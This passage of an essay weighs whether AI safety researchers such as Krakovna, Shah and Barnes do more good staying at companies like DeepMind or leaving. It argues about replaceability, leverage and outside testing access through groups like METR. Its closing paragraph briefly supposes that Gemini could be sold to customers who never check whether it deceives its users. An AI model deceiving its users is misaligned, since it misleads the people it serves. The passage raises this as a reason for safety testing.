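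The best answer to him starts from that concession. A capability researcher's resignation slows the race a little, while a safety researcher's only leaves the same models with less protection. Bengio's argument therefore applies much more strongly to capability researchers than to Krakovna or Shah, though the dispute over human feedback showed that the line between capability and safety work isn't sharp.

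A second answer is that the companies would hire someone else. An unnamed DeepMind employee told the BBC that early-career people could replace those who left over the company's mission. But if safety researchers are that easy to replace, they aren't achieving much by staying either. If they are hard to replace, as Shah believed, their departure would hurt, but their threat to leave might also win something. Turner thought this was true of only a handful of people at Google, and that promises lose their value when those people stay whatever the company does.

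Safety researchers also can't all work outside the AI companies, because testing organisations like METR depend on those companies for access to unreleased models, and that access is easier to get when someone inside wants them to have it. Barnes could test models independently partly because people who shared her worries had stayed at the companies.

Joining DeepMind in 2016 was a sensible bet for Leike and Krakovna. Its founders were in charge, the field was tiny, and outsiders had few capable systems to study. But they were relying on the founders, whose control over the company turned out to be limited. Someone deciding in late 2026 knows how the Pentagon deal ended, and should assume that Google can sell Gemini to customers who won't test whether it deceives its users. A job doing that testing may still be worth taking.
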